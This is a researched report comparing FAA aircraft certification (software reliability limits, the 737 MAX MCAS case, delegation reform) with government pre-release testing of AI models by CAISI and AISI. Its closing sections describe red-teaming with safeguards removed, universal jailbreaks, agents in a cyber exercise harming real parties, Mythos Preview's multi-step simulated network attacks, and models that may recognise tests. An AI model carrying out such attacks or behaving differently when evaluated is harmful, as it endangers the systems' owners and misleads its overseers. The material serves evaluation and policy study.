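To complete the evidence, the manufacturer must fly prototypes under an experimental certificate. Its application states the purpose of the flights, roughly how many it expects to make and where. The aircraft may not carry paying passengers, and it must stay inside an area the FAA assigns until the crew have shown they can control it throughout its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. Test flights take place over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic. The pilot must tell everybody on board that the aircraft is experimental, and the manufacturer must provide parachutes and a means of emergency exit on certification test flights.

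Company pilots fly the aircraft first, starting well within its predicted limits and moving towards them as engineers study the results. The manoeuvres become more demanding but, unlike in a drug trial, the number of people exposed stays small.

The manufacturer then sends the FAA a report of its own test flights. If the agency is satisfied with the report and the ground tests, it issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which lists the remaining official inspections and flights. FAA pilots, or pilots acting for the agency, take part in these flights. Only tests under an FAA-approved plan count as official evidence of compliance.

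Before an official flight, an inspector confirms that the aircraft carries the approved version of the software. Under the FAA's 2018 guidelines, the inspector can watch engineers load it or check the manufacturer's records against the part and version numbers. This establishes which version the flight results apply to, even if the developer later changes the software.

The last step for most aircraft is flying the aircraft to check that everything works reliably. This takes at least 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one per 100 hours, which is ten million times the target rate for catastrophic failures.

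### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing would close that gap. If software fails once in a billion hours on average, a tester who runs one copy day and night should expect to wait this long for the first failure:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours a year ≈ 114,000 years

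Their main example is stricter still, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce a failure. One failure is very weak statistical evidence, so a convincing test would take longer.

They then examined possible shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers fix bugs, and extend the line. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug appears more rarely than the last, and testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the twenty-third. For the other five programs in the experiment, encountering the last bug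 would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

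Three versions may still be safer than one, and Airbus uses different computers and software for some flight controls. But showing how much safer would require measuring joint failures directly, which again takes far too long. A hundred years of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure that occurs once in ten million hours.

Running tests faster than real time helps only when software receives inputs infrequently. If software receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

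### Whether good process means few failures

The calculation explains why regulators look beyond test results, but it does not show that a good process produces software that fails only once in a billion hours, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge. To prove that a design method yields such software, researchers would need to observe failure rates too low to measure. They can compare methods experimentally on programs that fail fairly often, but they have to judge whether the same ranking holds for programs that almost never fail.

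Certified software can still contain very rare faults. In October 2008, one of the three units supplying flight data to a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending brief false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. The flight-control software filtered out nearly all such errors, but it could not handle two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The aircraft pitched down suddenly off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. No realistic test programme would have run long enough to find this fault by chance, and the developer's reviews had also missed it.

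A developer therefore cannot claim a particular failure rate just because it met every objective. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure reliability in at least some cases, and that a developer that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk further. Measurement can also expose software that is much worse than its developer believes, since high failure rates show up quickly.

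Airliners' long safety record is the best argument for the current system, but it is hard to say how much of that record is due to DO-178C. Manufacturers also duplicate critical equipment, pilots can often recover from a fault, and airlines report incidents so that others can learn from them. There is also no fleet flying with uncertified software for comparison. Process evidence supports a more limited claim, that people looked for mistakes systematically, and it lets others check how they did so.

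### Changes to certified software

A certificate covers a particular design, so the manufacturer needs approval to change it. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect its airworthiness. All other changes are major. The FAA may approve minor changes by a method agreed beforehand, before seeing the data. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit the data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules.

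With software, the hard part is finding out which areas a change affects. The developer does a change impact analysis, using the recorded links to find which requirements, code and tests depend on the altered part. It also checks whether the new version takes more memory or time, since one program can delay another on the same computer. Then it repeats the affected tests. A small edit can have large effects, so the FAA warned in 2003 against classifying changes by the number of lines changed. For example, it said that adjusting a control setting within a range covered by earlier tests might well be minor, but that having to redo more than half of the coverage analysis was a sign that a change could affect safety.

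Unchanged software may need another review if its use changes. The same guidelines describe a computer that measures speed and altitude on small piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet. The original approval is not enough to install it on a business jet that flies at 50,000 feet.

Small changes can also add up. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the agency tightened its rules in 2000 because a series of individually approved changes had left some aircraft significantly different from the original product. The FAA now considers each change together with relevant earlier ones. A significant change must normally meet the latest rules, but the manufacturer can follow older ones for parts the change does not affect, or where the latest rules would add little safety or be impractical. Re-examining the whole aircraft after every change would be expensive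 and might discourage manufacturers from making improvements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, they must apply for a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate nearly the whole aircraft.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Software that learns from examples does not fit this system well. A reviewer can point to the code in the spoiler program that checks whether the wheels are turning, but a neural network that recognises a vehicle on the runway has no equivalent line. Its behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because a simple network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. A single test may run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will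 handle the next image.

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) argues that the FAA already has the legal power to regulate AI systems on board aircraft but needs to update its methods for software assurance and testing. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 and prefers to proceed case by case, starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm. EASA has moved towards general rules sooner. It developed "learning assurance", under which a developer must justify its choice of training data, control the training process and test the model on data it has not seen. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for AI in aviation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (accessed July 2026) reports that both agencies are developing guidance that adapts existing principles.

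Some companies are testing the certification process with modest products. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on a business aviation convention panel where Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described a machine-learning component that calculates the best cruising altitude. Collins chose a function that conventional software could already perform because its aim was to test the process. Ford said that after more than a year of work with the FAA, the company had proved it could be done, which is a weaker claim than saying the FAA had certified the component.

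Ford also stressed that Collins freezes its models after training, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable and lets an inspector identify the version on board, but it does not ensure that the output is right for untested inputs. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the panel that a developer must show that its training data represent the weather, lighting and terrain the aircraft will meet. He also wants conventional safeguards around the model that can detect a failure, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. With such a safeguard, the authority needs to trust the model itself less, provided that engineers can specify which outputs are dangerous, which is easier when the output is a cruising altitude than when a camera system misses an obstacle.

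Updates remain difficult to certify. After an ordinary software change, the developer can often show that most of the program is unaffected and reuse the earlier evidence for those parts. But retraining a neural network can change nearly every number in it, so a model that improves in fog may get worse in bright sunlight. Durand hopes that regulators and industry can agree on a way to approve periodic updates without full recertification.

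## The Boeing 737 MAX and checks delegated to the manufacturer

The FAA certificated the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing everyone on board. In both accidents, software pushed the nose down because a single sensor was sending it false readings. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had checked much of the safety case for that software, and key FAA engineers did not know how powerful it had become.

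### Why the FAA uses company employees

US law lets the FAA authorise private individuals to examine, test and inspect aircraft on its behalf. The agency has too few staff to check everything, and the people who know a new design best usually work for the company building it. Most other aviation authorities delegate too. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), delegates in many cases perform more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

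A manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. When the FAA delegates this work, one Boeing engineer may show compliance while another, acting for the FAA, makes the finding. Under earlier arrangements, the FAA usually appointed these engineers itself. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company to select and manage a unit of employees who act for the agency. Boeing pays the members of its unit and decides their promotions. Private assessors who work inside AI companies raise a similar question about independence.

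The FAA intended companies to check designs that were well understood, low in risk or not critical to safety, while its own engineers reviewed anything new or dangerous. The FAA also decides which rules apply and how much to delegate, audits the company unit that does the delegated checks, and issues the type certificate.

During the MAX programme, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Boeing's unit for delegated checks had about 1,500 people. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and they had to review the work the FAA had kept as well as audit the work it had delegated.

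The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%), and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%), according to the House committee. The work that the FAA first kept and later delegated included the safety documents for the software involved in the crashes.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the more efficient Airbus A320neo. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737 and mounted them further forward. In tight, fast turns, the new engines tended to push the nose up, so the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling rules. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

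The first version acted only if a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and other instruments showed that the aircraft was turning hard. It could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees.

Test flights then revealed unacceptable handling at low speed as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. In March 2016 two senior managers of the MAX programme approved an extension of MCAS to deal with this. A tail surface has less effect at low speed, so the new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. An aircraft can also stall in straight flight, so engineers removed the requirement that the aircraft be in a hard turn for MCAS to activate. That left the angle-of-attack reading as the main trigger. The MAX carries two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An earlier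 version, on Boeing's military tanker, had used two.

The software could also activate repeatedly. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

### The hazard rating

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in ordinary flight and "hazardous" in the fast turns MCAS was designed for. Boeing did not use the highest rating, "catastrophic". FAA standards do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so that rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor.

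The JATR team questioned how Boeing had met the limit of one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours. Boeing had counted the chance that the aircraft would be in the unusual flight conditions concerned, which it took to be one in 1,000. MCAS itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still pass:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The one-in-1,000 figure came from FAA guidance on choosing test flights, and the team did not consider it a standard basis for a safety calculation. Relying on it also offered no protection during an ordinary climb after take-off, when both accidents happened and for which Boeing had given the failure the lower rating.

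Boeing assumed in its ratings that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, and it allowed four seconds for them to react. A similar three-second assumption for autopilot failures dates from FAA guidance issued in 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The team pointed out that test pilots, unlike airline crews on routine flights, know a failure is coming. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

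A certification test of how the aircraft handled with its stabiliser in the wrong position used a three-second assumption too. Boeing calculated the error to test from the speed at which the pilots' switches move the stabiliser:

0.2 degrees per second × 3 seconds = 0.6 degrees

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, it would produce an error of about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and reach its limit of 2.5 degrees, four times the error in the test, in just over nine seconds.

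The analysis also treated the stabiliser movement as the pilots' only problem. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 can trigger a false stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing did not test how long a crew would need to notice the stabiliser moving during these warnings.

### Who knew about the change

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. According to the House committee, they warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan. Boeing had a financial reason to minimise training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator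 sessions to move to the MAX.

In March 2016, a few hours after the managers approved the extension, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the extension until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff were aware of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they were not. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. The JATR team found the description of MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received the hazard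 analysis just before official test flights began, too late to influence the design, and only as a summary without the detailed assumptions.

In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that determined pilot training. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Boeing's delegates had noticed some of the dangers. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016 a delegate questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activations. They raised these concerns with colleagues at Boeing, but the House committee found no sign that the FAA heard of the 2016 warning. Four delegates also knew about the 10-second simulator result. Investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing had no legal duty to report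 it.

Boeing's procedures discouraged delegates from talking to the FAA. The company expected them to try to settle questions inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers to clarify a technical method, but then had to give the unit a summary of the discussion. Experts therefore examined the design, as the FAA had intended when it delegated the work, but what they noticed did not reach the agency.

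### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, MCAS had also activated wrongly, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for such an emergency to the flight manual, and let the MAX keep flying.

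Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### What the inquiries concluded about delegation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported first, in September 2019. It was mainly concerned with the assumptions about pilots, although Insurance Journal (2019) summed up its recommendations as a call for better flight testing. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider how the combined effect of all the alerts from a failure would influence the crew's response, and to develop better methods for testing this. It took no position on how much work the FAA should delegate.

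In October the JATR team concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the FAA stays sufficiently involved, which it had not done in this case. The team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also reported signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing's delegates and doubted that the FAA office had enough experienced engineers. It warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because the people who wrote the rules could not foresee every way its systems might interact.

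A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary took a much more favourable view in its January 2020 report. It judged the certification system effective and recommended that the FAA continue to use the ODA. The FAA had certificated the MAX as a change to the 1967 design, and the committee did not think treating it as a new aircraft would have led to closer scrutiny. Its main proposal was that manufacturers adopt formal safety management systems, which airlines already had, to identify hazards and track how they deal with them.

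The House committee published the harshest report, in September 2020. Its Democratic staff, who had collected about 600,000 pages of documents and interviewed Boeing and FAA employees, blamed "excessive" delegation and conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The staff also described FAA managers overruling the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and on the 787's lightning protection.

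The inquiries disagree partly because they examined different things. The special committee assessed the whole certification system, and airlines' excellent safety record supported its conclusion. The House staff investigated only Boeing and the 737 MAX, and acknowledged that they had not looked at other companies' units. Their evidence about Boeing is strong because it comes from internal documents, but it cannot show that delegation fails elsewhere.

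Keeping more work at the FAA might not have been enough either. The agency chose what to delegate partly on the basis of Boeing's descriptions, which presented MCAS as a minor extension of an old system. An FAA engineer with the same incomplete papers might also have approved them. But the agency also had too few engineers to ask many questions, and it delegated approval of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing after first deciding to keep it. The evidence therefore best fits the JATR's conclusion that delegation can work if the authority hears about changes and has enough specialists to understand them. With MCAS, the FAA had neither the information nor the specialists it needed.

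### The 2020 reform law

The House bill that followed drew directly on the committee's findings, its sponsors explained (DeFazio and Larsen, *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). According to a fact sheet on the bill, reliance on one sensor had violated an FAA requirement (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), although Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX complied with the rules. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020.

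The law requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also disclose any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and any poor handling they need software to correct. Under these rules, a manufacturer could not lawfully withhold details of a function like MCAS, and it would have to report a simulator test that led it to expect a catastrophe. Manufacturers that knowingly withhold such information face civil penalties.

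Companies still choose their delegates, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each one at the large manufacturers before that person can act on the agency's behalf. The law forbids companies to interfere with delegates' work, for example by harassing them or giving them conflicting duties, and gives delegates the right to speak to FAA staff directly. The FAA must also check for itself the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature.

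Even with these protections, the manufacturer still employs the delegates. The law set up an expert panel to examine how the protections worked in practice. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against delegates through their pay or their ranking for layoffs.

### Recertification at home and abroad

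The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the control column alone. Pilots also have to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. The FAA responded to each recommendation from the NTSB, the JATR team and the special committee in its preliminary summary. DeFazio and Larsen (2020) pressed the agency to publish the data behind its decision, so that people outside the FAA and Boeing could check it.

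Before the crashes, foreign authorities had accepted much of the FAA's work. Under agreements between countries, the authority where a manufacturer is based does most of the checking, and others examine a limited list of points before issuing their own certificates. This spares manufacturers from repeating the same tests in every market. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the JATR findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority.

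The European agency, EASA, refused to leave approval of the MAX's design changes to the FAA. Its review covered more of the flight controls than MCAS, and it sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. It allowed flights to resume in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Canada conducted its own review and test flights and reopened its airspace to the MAX the same month. China did not accept Boeing's changes until December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX in January 2023.

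These reviews added safety measures as well as delay. Canada and EASA gave crews a procedure, not required by the FAA, for silencing a false stall warning. EASA also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data to show which sensor was wrong when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing agreed to develop one for the MAX 10, the largest version, and to fit it to other MAX aircraft later.

The agreements between authorities remain in force, and EASA still relies on the FAA for much routine work. But EASA now examines American designs more closely, especially new or critical features, and no longer assumes that an FAA finding is sufficient. A country with few aviation engineers cannot do this and has to rely on another authority's judgement, although it can now wait for EASA's as well as the FAA's.

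### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

Two more versions of the MAX needed certification under the new law. The FAA certified the small MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after a review of more than eight years. It reported that its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026).

The FAA certificated the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports a total of nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. The flight tests were complete by July, but the system safety assessments were still only 32% complete, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

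CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law, but Congress exempted it and the MAX 7 from one requirement. The law originally barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 without a modern system that sorts cockpit warnings by urgency. Both planes lack such a system and missed the deadline. In return for the exemption, Congress required Boeing to provide additional angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings.

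In late September 2026 Boeing disclosed a fault in an update to the MAX's navigation software, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). The FAA decided the fault was not a safety problem and certified the MAX 10 without requiring Boeing to fix it first. Boeing had once planned to start delivering the MAX 10 in 2020, but KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that the company expected to start in 2027.

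### Boeing regains the power to certify finished aircraft

Boeing never lost its ODA as a whole, but the FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019 and, because of production faults, for 787s in 2022. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September, Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors (FAA, 2025). This let the FAA compare Boeing's results with its own on the same production lines. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing's findings and its own had been comparable over eight months, and that Boeing could issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types from 20 July. The FAA continues to inspect and audit production, and wants its inspectors to spend more time on earlier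 stages of assembly.

An accident in January 2024 supports moving inspectors to earlier stages. A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. The FAA, not Boeing, was issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX when that aircraft left the factory, but by the final inspection the cabin lining hid the place where the bolts should have been.

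Alternating weeks tests a delegate better than a review of its procedures does, because it compares actual decisions. But it can only reveal fairly common differences. If Boeing had certified 200 aircraft without missing a serious defect, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only a miss rate above 1.5%. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The comparison also covered finished aircraft, while the mistakes over MCAS were in the design. An inspector checking a new MAX in 2018 could have confirmed that it matched the approved design exactly, even though that design made MCAS rely on one sensor.

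## What government testers of unreleased AI models are given

CAISI and AISI, the government institutes that test unreleased AI models, see only what a developer agrees to show them. No law penalizes developers for withholding safety-critical information from the institutes, whereas aircraft manufacturers that knowingly withhold it from the FAA have faced civil penalties since the reform law of 2020. The institutes have made only parts of their agreements with developers public. Most of what outsiders know about the access comes from developers' documents and AISI's published results.

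### From the 2023 pledges to the agreements of May 2026

In July 2023, seven American developers promised the White House that independent experts would test their models before release. At the first AI Safety Summit that November, governments accepted that they also had a role in testing new models (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's AISI was the first to start, and was testing unreleased models by February 2024. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to run joint tests and share access to models.

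CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding with no legal force, under which the company would provide models before and after their public release. In their first joint tests, the institute and its UK counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but published the results afterwards. Anthropic released its model on 22 October and the results were published on 19 November, while OpenAI released o1 on 5 December and the results were published on 18 December.

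In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it a new mandate. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The main public source on the terms is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios'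 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On the day of the CAISI announcement, it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI risks.

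### Which version, and for how long

Testers usually receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point during its development. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. Other testers have had only an early version. Before an official test flight, an FAA inspector confirms that the aircraft carries the approved software, but NIST described no similar check that the model CAISI tested is the one the developer releases.

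NIST also did not say how long before release CAISI gets a model. Some developers give this information in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and tests. A Substack author, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of an AI model, spot-checked them and advised readers to verify anything important. The entries for the two government institutes all concern Anthropic models:

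| Model | Release | AISI's access | CAISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | From 22 September | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 8 days from 13 November | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | One week |

Red-teaming means trying to get past a model's safeguards or make it misbehave. Most developers disclose no dates, so these cases may not be typical. All the cases predate Executive Order 14409 and its 30-day review.

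Private testers have sometimes had more time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before release. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers.

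A few days is less time than drug regulators get. The FDA has 30 days to review an application for a first trial, and the sponsor has already done the experiments. AI testers have to run their own experiments, which take longer as models become able to work for longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed in a simulated attack. An institute with three working days could run many attempts at once, but it would not have time to study the first results and then design a better test.

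### Removed safeguards and classified tests

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary release version refuses some requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block some of them. If a tester asks the release version to help plan a cyber attack and gets no help, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards stopped it. Testers need to know which, because someone may find a way past the safeguards after release.

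Testers can use a version with reduced safeguards to measure a model's skill, but not how well the released product is protected. For that, they need to attack the model with its safeguards on, which AISI also does. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that AISI's experts needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

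Removing safeguards also makes the tests more dangerous. In 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber exercises had acted against real people and organisations.

The May 2026 agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified work in its 2025 mandate. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Officials who know how a weapon is built, or which software flaws an intelligence agency has found, can ask a model questions they could not ask in an open test. The results are likely to be secret as well. The number of classified CAISI evaluations is not public.

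### Queries and model internals

The simplest form of access lets a tester send requests to a model and read its replies. A developer can also show the tester the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or let the tester retrain the model. The deepest access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the calculations it performs on each request. A tester with this access can look for signs that the model has recognised a test, which its answers may not reveal.

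Neither NIST nor the companies have announced which of these CAISI receives under the 2026 agreements, but OpenAI has described what it gave AISI in 2025 to test its safeguards against biological misuse. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI supplied versions of its models with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. This is much more than the ability to query a model, but it is not the same as access to the weights.

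Developers have good reason to protect weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying or keeping its safeguards. Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, which develops ways to evaluate a model while both sides keep their data confidential, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

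The right to publish is the least documented part of the arrangements. NIST said the agreements support "information-sharing" and voluntary improvements to products, but did not say whether CAISI needs a developer's consent to publish a result. AISI publishes some results, usually after the model is released, and developers include others in their system cards. It is also not public whether a company can ask AISI to leave something out.

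### Simulated attacks by Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed officials in Washington shortly before Hassett proposed treating AI like a drug. AISI first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to obtain a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

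Each of these exercises tests a separate skill, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, and no model had finished before.

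Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a tester with more money or time might have seen more successes.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer one also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the first version never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was better. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates as much as a new release can. This is a serious problem for an institute that receives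 one early checkpoint a week before launch.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

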